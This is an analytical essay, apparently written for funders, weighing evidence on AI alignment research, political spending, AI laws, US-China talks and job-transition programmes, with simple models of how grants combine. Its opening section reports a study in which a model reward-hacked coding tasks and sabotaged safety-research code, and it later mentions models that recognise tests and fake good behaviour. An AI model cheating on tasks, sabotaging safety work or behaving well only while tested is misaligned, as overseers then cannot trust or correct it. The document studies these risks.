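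*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to those tasks, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model cheated as much as before. Anthropic, whose researchers led the work, has since used the technique in training its Claude models.

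Counting papers would miss most of the results of research. The test that stopped GPT-6.1 was a company's internal check, and its value doesn't depend on publication. A paper reduces risk directly only if its method works on the models people will run, a developer adopts it, and the developer would not otherwise have found something as good. If one paper in five meets each condition, and the conditions are independent, fewer than one in a hundred meets all three. These numbers only illustrate how a field could publish thousands of papers and change very little.

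*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many safety benchmarks with measures of general ability and found that scores on a good number of them rise with general ability. An improvement reported on such a benchmark might have come anyway with the next, more capable model.

All of these results come from models whose bad behaviour testers could still catch. They are decent evidence that alignment work improves current systems, but much weaker evidence that it will work on a system that reliably recognises tests and behaves well only until they end.

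### What political money has bought

Money for AI policy in the United States goes partly into lobbying current officials and partly into elections. US law bars private foundations from taking part in election campaigns and taxes their lobbying, so most of the figures below describe spending by others. They still help show what a foundation's research or public education has to compete with.

The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates spending billions of dollars on campaigning for AI safety, puts the AI industry's federal lobbying in 2025 at $105 million, compared with $310,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety group. The ratio is about 340 to 1, but it compares a whole industry with a single organisation. The $105 million is also uncertain, because American companies disclose their total lobbying costs and the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on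 each subject.

The blog also gives Nvidia as an example of successful lobbying. The chipmaker spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then weakened export controls on chips, and the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, failed to become law. The lobbying may have influenced these outcomes, but companies also lobby more when the government is about to decide something they care about, so the spending and the decisions would have come close together even if the lobbying had achieved nothing.

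Political scientists have found ways round this problem in other fields, with mixed results on the influence of money. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had an activist group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings, and randomised whether the request revealed that the attendees had donated to campaigns. When it did, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. This is good evidence that donations increase access, but the study did not measure what the access achieved. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side did not reliably win, and that defending the existing rules was a larger advantage than money.

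Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying changed the chance that a policy passed by very little, but the policies were worth so much to energy companies that the average return on their spending was above 130 per cent. By the same logic, safety advocacy could be worth funding even if it nearly always fails.

A campaign's effect on a bill's chance of passing is also nearly impossible to observe. If a $1 million campaign raised that chance from 30 to 32 per cent, a researcher would need more than 8,000 comparable bills with a campaign and as many without one to detect the difference reliably, and a funder will see perhaps a dozen in its lifetime.

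The 2026 congressional elections were a larger but badly designed test of political spending on AI. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the president of OpenAI and the founders of an investment firm, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

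Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety and lost his race for Congress. Stan gives slightly higher figures of more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million in support.

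The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's loss was not clearly a defeat for the safety side, which spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Leading the Future spent $8 million and still ended up with a nominee who took the subject seriously, though it may have deterred other politicians from writing AI safety laws. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). A losing candidate has reasons to say so, but both sides may have bought publicity for the same subject.

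After that race, the networks mostly avoided close contests. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Money spent in a safe seat may earn the winner's goodwill, but the win is not evidence that the money worked. Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. Stan also reports that most Republicans whom either camp backed in the closest races lost, which may have more to do with their party than with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

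Even the totals for electoral spending are uncertain. Bot Mutiny, drawing on Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a move that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. It is also easy to overcount by including money such as Anthropic's $20 million gift to a nonprofit associated with Public First, which was given on the condition that the recipient not use it on elections.

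Public opinion seems to have moved for reasons other than either side's spending. In a spring 2026 poll cited by The Counterfactual, 24 per cent of voters treated AI as an important issue, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. The AI safety movement's most ambitious film had sold roughly 64,000 cinema tickets. Yet Stan reports that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sledge's sources attribute the public's anger to the data centres themselves and to fear for jobs.

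### Laws passed, laws blocked and who gets the credit

Laws are a better measure of results than elections, because they bind companies. California passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act in 2025, and New York adopted the RAISE Act at the end of that year. Advocates also helped block a provision in a federal budget bill that would have held back state AI laws for years. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. A funder who counted only new laws would give the provision's opponents no credit for this.

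California's law has had at least one visible effect. In May 2026, OpenAI released a document setting out how it assesses risks and responds to incidents, and CIO Dive reports that the company said it was responding to the law's disclosure requirements. But OpenAI (2026) says the document describes how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. Its older safety framework remains the foundation and in places goes further than the law requires. So the law has led to disclosure, which helps outsiders check on a company, but nobody has good evidence yet on whether it has made any model safer.

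Dividing the credit for a law among its supporters is even harder. California's governor vetoed an AI bill in 2024 after an expensive fight, then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report helped shape a less strict law that passed in 2025. The 2024 campaign would have been judged a total loss that autumn, but by the following autumn it looked like part of a success. A funder who judges governance grants after one legislative session will often misjudge whether they helped or did harm.

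Outside events can also cause policy changes that might otherwise be credited to funding. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four California bills on subjects such as independent safety assessments and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. Lehane writes that the company had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. If this is right, the bills gained a powerful supporter because of what the models could do, not because of a donor. But someone had to have drafted the bills already. Much of the value of governance work may come from having a usable text ready when an event changes people's minds. If so, the funding will look wasted in most years, until such an event happens.

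It is uncertain how well the results of policy work will carry over to advanced AI, because the laws passed so far mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. These requirements are useful foundations, but they do not show whether a legislature could stop a company or country from running a system the legislature believed to be dangerous.

### Talks between governments

The clearest results of diplomacy in 2026 were the September dialogue between American and Chinese officials and the agreement on an incident channel that followed. A meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November added little in writing. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,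 went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the commitment, which sets a precedent for putting Bessent's version in writing. His version covers far more decisions and is far easier for either government to deny later.

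A communication channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. The AI incident channel may work better, since a runaway AI agent could threaten both countries at once. The first serious incident will provide the real evidence, and until then a funder can count the agreement as an opportunity rather than a result.

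Co-operation among friendlier governments has produced more technical work. Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model. They found that small differences in how each one set up a test could change the score. This matters because governments can't agree on a limit that each of them measures differently. In late 2025, the network replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement and evaluation. The network has given its members better shared methods, but it has no power to act on what they find.

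Funders usually turn to the Cold War for longer-run evidence. Scientists from both sides began meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. American participants argued, there and elsewhere, that missile defences would speed up the arms race by pushing each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected this argument when the American defence secretary made it in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) gives the scientists' contacts a substantial share of the credit. The treaty came fifteen years after the first conference and lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

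Private funders sometimes paid for work that governments would not do. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Governments had argued for decades over whether anyone could monitor a test ban from inside the other country, and the project demonstrated such monitoring in practice. Yet the treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

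Some agreements came quickly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the AI incident channel similarly followed a summer of alarming incidents. Crises create demand for agreements, and whether anyone has a sensible one to offer depends on earlier talks. It would be rash to budget on the assumption that a crisis will come, but the pattern implies that quiet years are a poor guide to the value of dialogue.

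These histories also make diplomacy look more successful than it is, because people write books about the talks that led to treaties and forget the rest. No one has a reliable count of private dialogues that led nowhere, so the success rate of such dialogues is unknown. Arms control is also an imperfect guide to AI. Satellites could count missile sites, but the weights of an AI model fit on a few disks, and two data centres doing quite different work can look identical from above. Timing may be a bigger problem. A fifteen-year wait was tolerable for missile defence, but an AI agreement that took that long could easily come too late to help.

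### Retraining, wage insurance and help with job search

Economic transition work has by far the best evidence, though nearly all of it concerns job losses that AI didn't cause. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people around the world. Training raised employment by about 2 percentage points in the first year after it ended and by 6 to 7 points after that. The slow start makes sense because people in a classroom aren't looking for work, so a funder who evaluates a course after twelve months will probably underrate it. Most of the studies were not randomised, so part of the later gain could reflect the kind of people who sign up rather than the training.

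A large American trial, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017), had less encouraging results. It randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to three levels of access: basic services such as job listings, those services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus possible funding for training. Help from staff raised earnings, but access to training funding added nothing that the researchers could detect over 30 months. Many people without access to the programme's funding found training elsewhere, so the trial measured the value of an extra source of funding rather than of training itself. That is still the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to add money.

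Some training courses raise earnings much more than others. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of programmes that work closely with employers to train low-paid workers for a particular industry, such as healthcare or information technology. Earnings rose by about an eighth to a third after training, and the gains lasted. However, these programmes screen applicants for those likely to finish. They may not work as well for half a million people as for a few hundred, and employers may not have enough vacancies. They also depend on picking an industry that will keep hiring. Information technology looked like a safe choice when most of these trials began, but it is now among the fields most exposed to AI.

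The closest precedent for a job programme responding to an AI shock may be America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Two evaluations of it reached opposite results. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants were earning less after four years. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some officials approved applications more readily than others, so acceptance was partly luck. Accepted workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain shrank over time. Hyman's result deserves more weight because his method deals better with hidden differences between the groups and his longer follow-up gives training more time to raise earnings.

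There is less evidence on wage insurance, which the OpenAI Foundation lists among its interests, but it is fairly consistent. The trade programme offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who took a new, lower-paid job. It covered half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years, so someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above the minimum age with people just below it. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appears to have paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit payments.

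An earlier Canadian trial, reported in *Testing a Re-employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 1999), found a smaller effect. The trial offered a randomly chosen group three-quarters of their lost pay for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. Full-time employment rose by about 4 percentage points, but the government saved little on unemployment benefits. Both studies found that employment rose, but they differ on whether the government gets its money back, which matters a good deal to a foundation hoping a ministry will take over its pilot.

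Help with job search is cheap and works quickly, but some of the gains come from displacing other jobseekers. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested this in 235 areas of France by randomly varying the share of educated young jobseekers who got intensive help. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but this advantage later disappeared. Jobseekers in the same areas who did not get help did worse, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial would have missed this harm because it compares the people who get help with the jobseekers they displace.

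That result is the most worrying one for advanced AI. If AI cut the number of jobs in many occupations at once, a programme that helped its participants get jobs ahead of other applicants could do very well in its own evaluation and add almost nothing to total employment. Retraining has a similar weakness, since it depends on some other occupation still needing people. All these trials took place in economies that were creating jobs faster than any one industry was losing them.

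### How many workers will need help

A programme's value also depends on how many people need it, and studies from 2026 disagree on the number. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford University, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. This does not imply a collapse in jobs overall, and the paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

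Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. This seriously challenges the other studies, because a weak economy hits new entrants first whatever the cause, but it doesn't refute them. The Stanford and French studies compare more and less exposed groups, which removes the effect of a slump that hits all young workers equally, but not of one that hits technology and office work hardest. The results may also differ because the countries do.

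If the Stanford and French findings do reflect AI, the best-tested remedies may not suit the people affected, who are mostly young and are not getting hired in the first place. Wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who has never had a job, and the strongest evidence for it comes from workers over 50. Industry-specific training fits better, and subsidies to employers who take on beginners might too, though these have a separate and mixed record.

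The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that workers should be helped now despite uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses. This argument is persuasive for measures that would be worthwhile in an ordinary recession, such as one-to-one help from job centre staff. It is weaker for a scheme that makes sense only if AI displaces millions of people. In that case, a funder's first grant might be better spent on finding out whether such displacement is happening.

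The four bodies of evidence measure such different things that a common score would hide more than it revealed.

| Activity | Kind of evidence | Main result | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Company decisions after tests; controlled experiments on models | Tests have stopped or delayed releases, and some training methods sharply cut bad behaviour in the laboratory | Whether results hold for models that recognise tests |
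| Governance | Spending records, histories of laws, and studies of lobbying in other fields | States have passed disclosure laws, and heavy election spending has had little clear effect | What any one funder changed, and whether the laws make models safer |
| International engagement | Official accounts of recent talks; Cold War case histories | An incident channel and shared testing methods, with large but slow and rare payoffs in the past | How often dialogues fail, and whether the channel works in a crisis |
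| Economic transition work | Randomised trials and other evaluations of job programmes | Modest gains from most programmes, and larger ones from selective training tied to an industry | Whether the gains survive a fall in jobs across many occupations, and how many people will need help |

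## Activities that need each other and activities that replace each other

The worked example added up the benefits of each activity as if none of them affected the others. In practice, a method for detecting deception in a model does little good if no developer uses it, and a law that requires the method does little good if the method fails. Two activities are **complements** if the success of either makes the other worth more, and **substitutes** if it makes the other worth less.

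### The same numbers with opposite results

Let a be the chance that alignment methods work and g the chance that rules get developers to adopt them. Suppose a is 0.8, g is 0.1, and the two events are independent. A funder can afford to raise either a or g by 0.05.

Suppose research succeeds with probability a = 0.8 and governance with probability g = 0.1, independently of each other. If a good outcome needs both, its probability is a × g, or 0.08. A governance grant that raises g to 0.15 increases this to 0.12, while a research grant that raises a to 0.85 increases it only to 0.085. The governance grant therefore adds eight times as much to the probability of a good outcome.

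Now suppose that success in either research or governance is enough. Developers adopt any method that works, even if no law requires it, and successful rules are strict enough to keep dangerous systems out of use even when the methods fail. The outcome is then bad only if both fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g), or 0.82. The research grant now does four and a half times as much good as the governance grant.

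| | Chance of success now | Gain from raising a by 0.05 | Gain from raising g by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (complements) | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Either enough (substitutes) | 0.82 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

With complements, a grant's value depends on the proportional rise in an activity's chance of success. The governance grant raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.15, an increase of a half, while the research grant raises it from 0.8 to 0.85, an increase of only a sixteenth. With substitutes, the value depends on the proportional fall in the chance of failure, which the research grant cuts by a quarter and the governance grant by an eighteenth. The reference entry *Defense in depth* applies this to layers of protection. Halving the chance that a threat gets past one layer halves the total risk, whatever that chance was to begin with.

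All this assumes that an increase of 0.05 costs the same in both activities. If raising g costs more than eight times as much as raising a, research is the better use of money even when both are needed. That is quite possible, because the millions spent on the 2026 elections had little clear effect.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the methods add nothing. Research and rules could also fail together, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities might both break the safety methods and happen too fast for legislators to keep up. With perfect correlation, the chance of success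 in the example is the lower of a and g when both are needed, and the higher when either is enough.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists draw a similar distinction between public goods, which people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), sorts them by how contributions combine. For many goods, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, the contributions add up. For a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, so nobody can eradicate a disease while one country still has it. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution matters. The March of Dimes, an American charity, for example, paid for research on polio vaccines that the whole world now uses.

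Someone who contributes less to a weakest-link good can reduce the benefit to everyone, including themselves, which gives them a reason to contribute. With a best-shot good, any effort short of the best is wasted, so people are tempted to wait for someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding, or benefiting without contributing, would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A country may still pay for a best-shot good alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost, but it may also wait in the hope that another country will pay, according to a review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*.

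A technical discovery in alignment looks like a best-shot good. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, puts the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent system in this class. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. A fifth team that repeats what four stronger teams are doing adds less than one that tries a different approach, even an approach less likely to succeed, because the different approach may work when the others fail.

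The comparison with vaccines has limits. A polio vaccine still has to reach every country before the disease disappears, and an alignment method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety advances make AI more capable, which gives governments and companies a reason to keep them secret.

International limits on AI look more like a weakest-link good, since one country that goes on building a dangerous system exposes all the others. AI Impacts instead describes restraint between governments as "mutual restraint", a separate class in Barrett's later work for goods that countries supply by not doing something. This classification affects what a funder should pay for. In the campaign against smallpox, the last country to eliminate the disease could permanently stop paying for vaccination, so it had a strong reason to finish.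 Some poor countries lacked the means, and about $100 million in international aid helped to bring the world savings and other benefits worth $1.35 billion a year. The last country to hold out against a limit on AI might instead gain a large lead over its rivals. Aid would not persuade it to accept the limit, but inspections and credible penalties might.

Mutual restraint therefore seems to better describe a limit on building stronger systems. The weakest-link description fits tasks that most governments would want to carry out if they could, such as protecting model weights from theft or reporting incidents.

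A limit also becomes harder to enforce as more countries must observe it. Barrett argues that two countries can often enforce a bargain because each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other does. That is encouraging for a deal between Washington and Beijing, but other developers may soon catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models with freely downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An agreement that covered only the leaders would soon leave out much dangerous capability.

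The remaining activities are mixtures. Blomquist and colleagues treat common safety standards as a good that each country's contribution adds to, but they warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules, which would make the weakest rules matter more. A well-made scenario is a best-shot good because any government can reuse it, whereas a tabletop exercise mainly helps the officials who take part. A wage insurance payment goes to one worker, so it isn't a public good.

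The value of wage insurance still depends on the other activities. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security are among the main barriers to adopting AI agents. If alignment research removed those doubts, companies would probably adopt agents faster and some workers would lose their jobs sooner. That would make economic transition work more valuable, so alignment research and economic transition work would be complements.

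### Whether safety research needs legislation

Some campaigners argue that a funder with a great deal of money should put much of it into politics. They reason that an advance in AI safety reduces risk only if developers use it, that developers won't use it unless the law makes them, and that legislation would make them. They conclude that political work is the better use of the money.

A method helps only if developers use it, but research can also reduce risk by giving governments evidence that a system is dangerous.

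Developers sometimes act without a law, so the claim that they won't is too broad. They already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dung and Mai explain that companies want it for commercial reasons, because it makes models more useful and less likely to insult customers. OpenAI's wider monitoring followed an accident rather than a law.

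To allow for this in the example, let v be the chance that developers adopt a working method without any rule. The chance of success is then a × (v + (1 − v) × g), because rules make a difference only when developers would not have acted anyway. If v is zero, the governance grant raises the chance of success by eight times as much as the research grant. If v is 0.5, the research grant is slightly better, raising it by 0.0275 compared with 0.02 for the governance grant. The two grants are equally effective when v is about 0.41.

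A single value of v would hide large differences between methods, and the campaigners' case is strongest for methods that put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. They found that human feedback and two other methods that put companies at little disadvantage share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three may fail if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. A proposed system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but not act, avoids most of these weaknesses. But it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has a strong reason not to build it. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. If they are right, companies will voluntarily adopt methods that tend to fail together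 and neglect those that would add the most protection. Legislation could change that, as could public funding to develop the neglected methods.

Competition makes voluntary adoption less likely. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that researchers writing about the AI race largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They mainly disagree about whether developers and governments can make cooperation credible and enforceable. So even researchers who agree with campaigners about the problem may doubt that the campaigners' solution would work.

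Legislation cannot require a method that does not exist. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, acknowledged that the science of building trustworthy AI did not fully cover all the risks. A legislature could instead ban the release of a system until its developer shows that it is safe, without specifying the method. If research found no way to show this, the system would stay off the market, so the law would partly substitute for research. The ban would also give companies a reason to pay for research. But regulators would still need a test they could trust, and a model that recognises tests may pass one without being safe.

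Whether the need for legislation justifies spending the money on politics depends on which harm the funder wants to prevent. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. On child safety and abusive images, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. Governance work could help put existing tools to use in that area. For loss of control over advanced systems, their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A law can't produce such tests, so there is a stronger case for spending the next dollar on research.

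### One funder's split and the world's split

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive if it does. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, which makes the layers substitutes in the sense used here. The paper nevertheless concludes that society should usually invest substantially in all of them. One reason is diminishing returns.

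That advice applies to the world's total spending, and a small funder shouldn't split its own budget the same way. Suppose that doubling the money spent on any layer halves the chance that a catastrophe gets past it. The best split of the total is then a third each for prevention, response and resilience. Suppose also that others already spend 90 on prevention, 20 on response and 10 on resilience, and a small funder has 6 to add. Giving 2 to each layer reduces the risk by about 26 per cent, but giving all 6 to resilience reduces it by about 38 per cent.

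The small funder does better by putting everything into one layer because this brings the world's total closer to equal thirds. The equal-marginal rule still holds, but it applies to everyone's combined spending. A funder with 240 could bring all three layers up to 120 by giving 30, 100 and 110, so its own split would be much closer to equal thirds.

AI preparedness may have a gap of this kind in crisis response. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. The paper proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios, stating what they would do and what would trigger those actions. Officials could then find gaps and contradictions before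 a crisis. The benefits would be spread across society, while the costs would fall on those who had to prepare, which helps explain why others haven't funded it. Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risk, and doesn't estimate how much harm the registry would prevent. The paper makes a better case that crisis response is neglected than that money spent on it would achieve much.

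When activities are complements, a small grant often does the most good by filling a gap that keeps other people's work from being useful. For example, researchers might have a good test for deception and legislators might want to require it, but nobody has written the technical standard that a regulator would need. Writing the standard may be dull, but it could make two much larger investments useful.

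A second gap can make this plan much less effective. Suppose that success in the original example also depends on whether inspectors can check that developers comply, and that the chance they can is only 0.1. Raising g by 0.05 now adds 0.004 instead of 0.04. If another funder raises the inspectors' chance by 0.05 at the same time, the two grants together add 0.01, which is more than the 0.008 sum of their separate gains. Small funders therefore have good reason to tell each other which gap they plan to fill.

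A funder cannot close some gaps by spending more. If two governments refuse to meet, for example, the money would do more good in work that is useful without an agreement between them, such as a safety method that developers would adopt on their own.

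## How much money each activity can use

An activity's **absorptive capacity** is the amount of money it can use in a given period before a lack of people, projects or oversight makes further spending wasteful. In the worked example, the best split gave 44 of the funder's 100 to international engagement, where others were spending 20. That would more than triple spending in the field in a year. There would have to be enough experienced advisers to hire, and governments would have to be willing to meet more often.

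In the model, absorptive capacity limits how much money each activity can use. Suppose international engagement can use only 15 of this funder's budget of 100 this year, and anything above that achieves nothing. The funder gives it 15 and divides the other 85 among the other activities by the equal-marginal rule.

| Activity | Split without a ceiling | Split if international engagement can use only 15 |
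|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 19 | 36 |
| Scenario planning | 11 | 13 |
| Economic transition work | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 26 | 36 |
| International engagement | 44 | 15 |

The ceiling reduces the good the funder can do by about 8 per cent. Overlooking it causes a larger loss, because a funder that gives the activity all 44 wastes 29 of it and does 21 per cent less good than one that moves the 29 elsewhere.

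Funded activities below their ceilings still share one marginal return, now 0.22. International engagement stops at a return of 15/35 = 0.43 because nobody could use the next unit. The funder would gain the difference, 0.21, by raising that ceiling by one unit and moving a unit there from another activity. A unit spent on raising the ceiling would have earned 0.22 elsewhere, so it pays for itself if it raises the ceiling by slightly more than one unit for a year, or by roughly a third of a unit for three years. Training a young diplomat who then works on AI for a decade could easily achieve this.

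In practice, the returns on extra funding usually fall steeply for a while before they reach zero, as managers lose track of what their staff are doing.

### What runs out first

Alignment research has plenty of beginners but too few senior researchers to supervise them. AI safety fellowships, which train people for research and policy jobs, should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. More money for fellowships could produce graduates whom nobody has time to supervise. Hiring senior people away from AI companies would let the field use more money, but most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so $10 million would pay for only ten to twenty of them for a year.

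Researchers also need organisations to work in. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) shows the scale of the problem by comparing $50 billion, a possible annual sum from new AI fortunes, with the budgets of respected organisations. It would pay for 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. Some safety groups have become large. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But an organisation can't double every year without trouble, because the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the staff, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

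That arithmetic comes from *The Absorption Problem* (2026), an essay by the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. The essay also describes delays caused by governments. GiveDirectly needs one to two years to start work in a new country, partly because a minister or president often has to approve. In Uganda, it had neglected its relations with officials, and when rumours spread that it was buying votes, the government shut it down. It took two years to recover. More money would not have shortened that recovery, and it is no more likely to speed up a treaty.

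After a pilot succeeds, the government's ability to run the programme can also limit how much money the activity can use. In a Kenyan experiment that the essay describes, a programme of contract teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations when a charity ran it, but had no detectable effect when the government ran it. A foundation that hopes a ministry will take over its wage insurance pilot should therefore consider the ministry's ability to run the scheme when estimating how much money the activity can use.

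Economic transition programmes vary the most in how much money they can use. Wage insurance payments have almost no limit, while training tied to one industry has quite a low one. Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), in *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, argue that existing charities could use far more than they get. They point to the donor MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion in large, unconditional gifts. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90 per cent of recipients reported benefits such as stronger finances and larger programmes.

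Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz help to run a job-training charity, so they have an interest in the answer. The recipients were also describing their own organisations, and a stronger balance sheet doesn't show whether more jobseekers found good work. The study is decent evidence that well-chosen charities can take a large gift without collapsing, but CEP's *What funders miss when they treat capacity as the goal* warns that funders sometimes pay for a programme to grow while the finances supporting it remain too weak.

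### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers also have to decide which applicants to fund. They check each applicant's plan, record and budget, and increasingly they look for gaps and recruit people to fill them. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised for at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists to work on catastrophic risks. It said that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding", that each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and that many directed over $50 million in their first year.

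*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post from inside the organisation, gives higher figures for AI. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, it says, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Both documents are job advertisements, so they may exaggerate the importance of the work. But the figures are plausible, because three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team moved $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million each.

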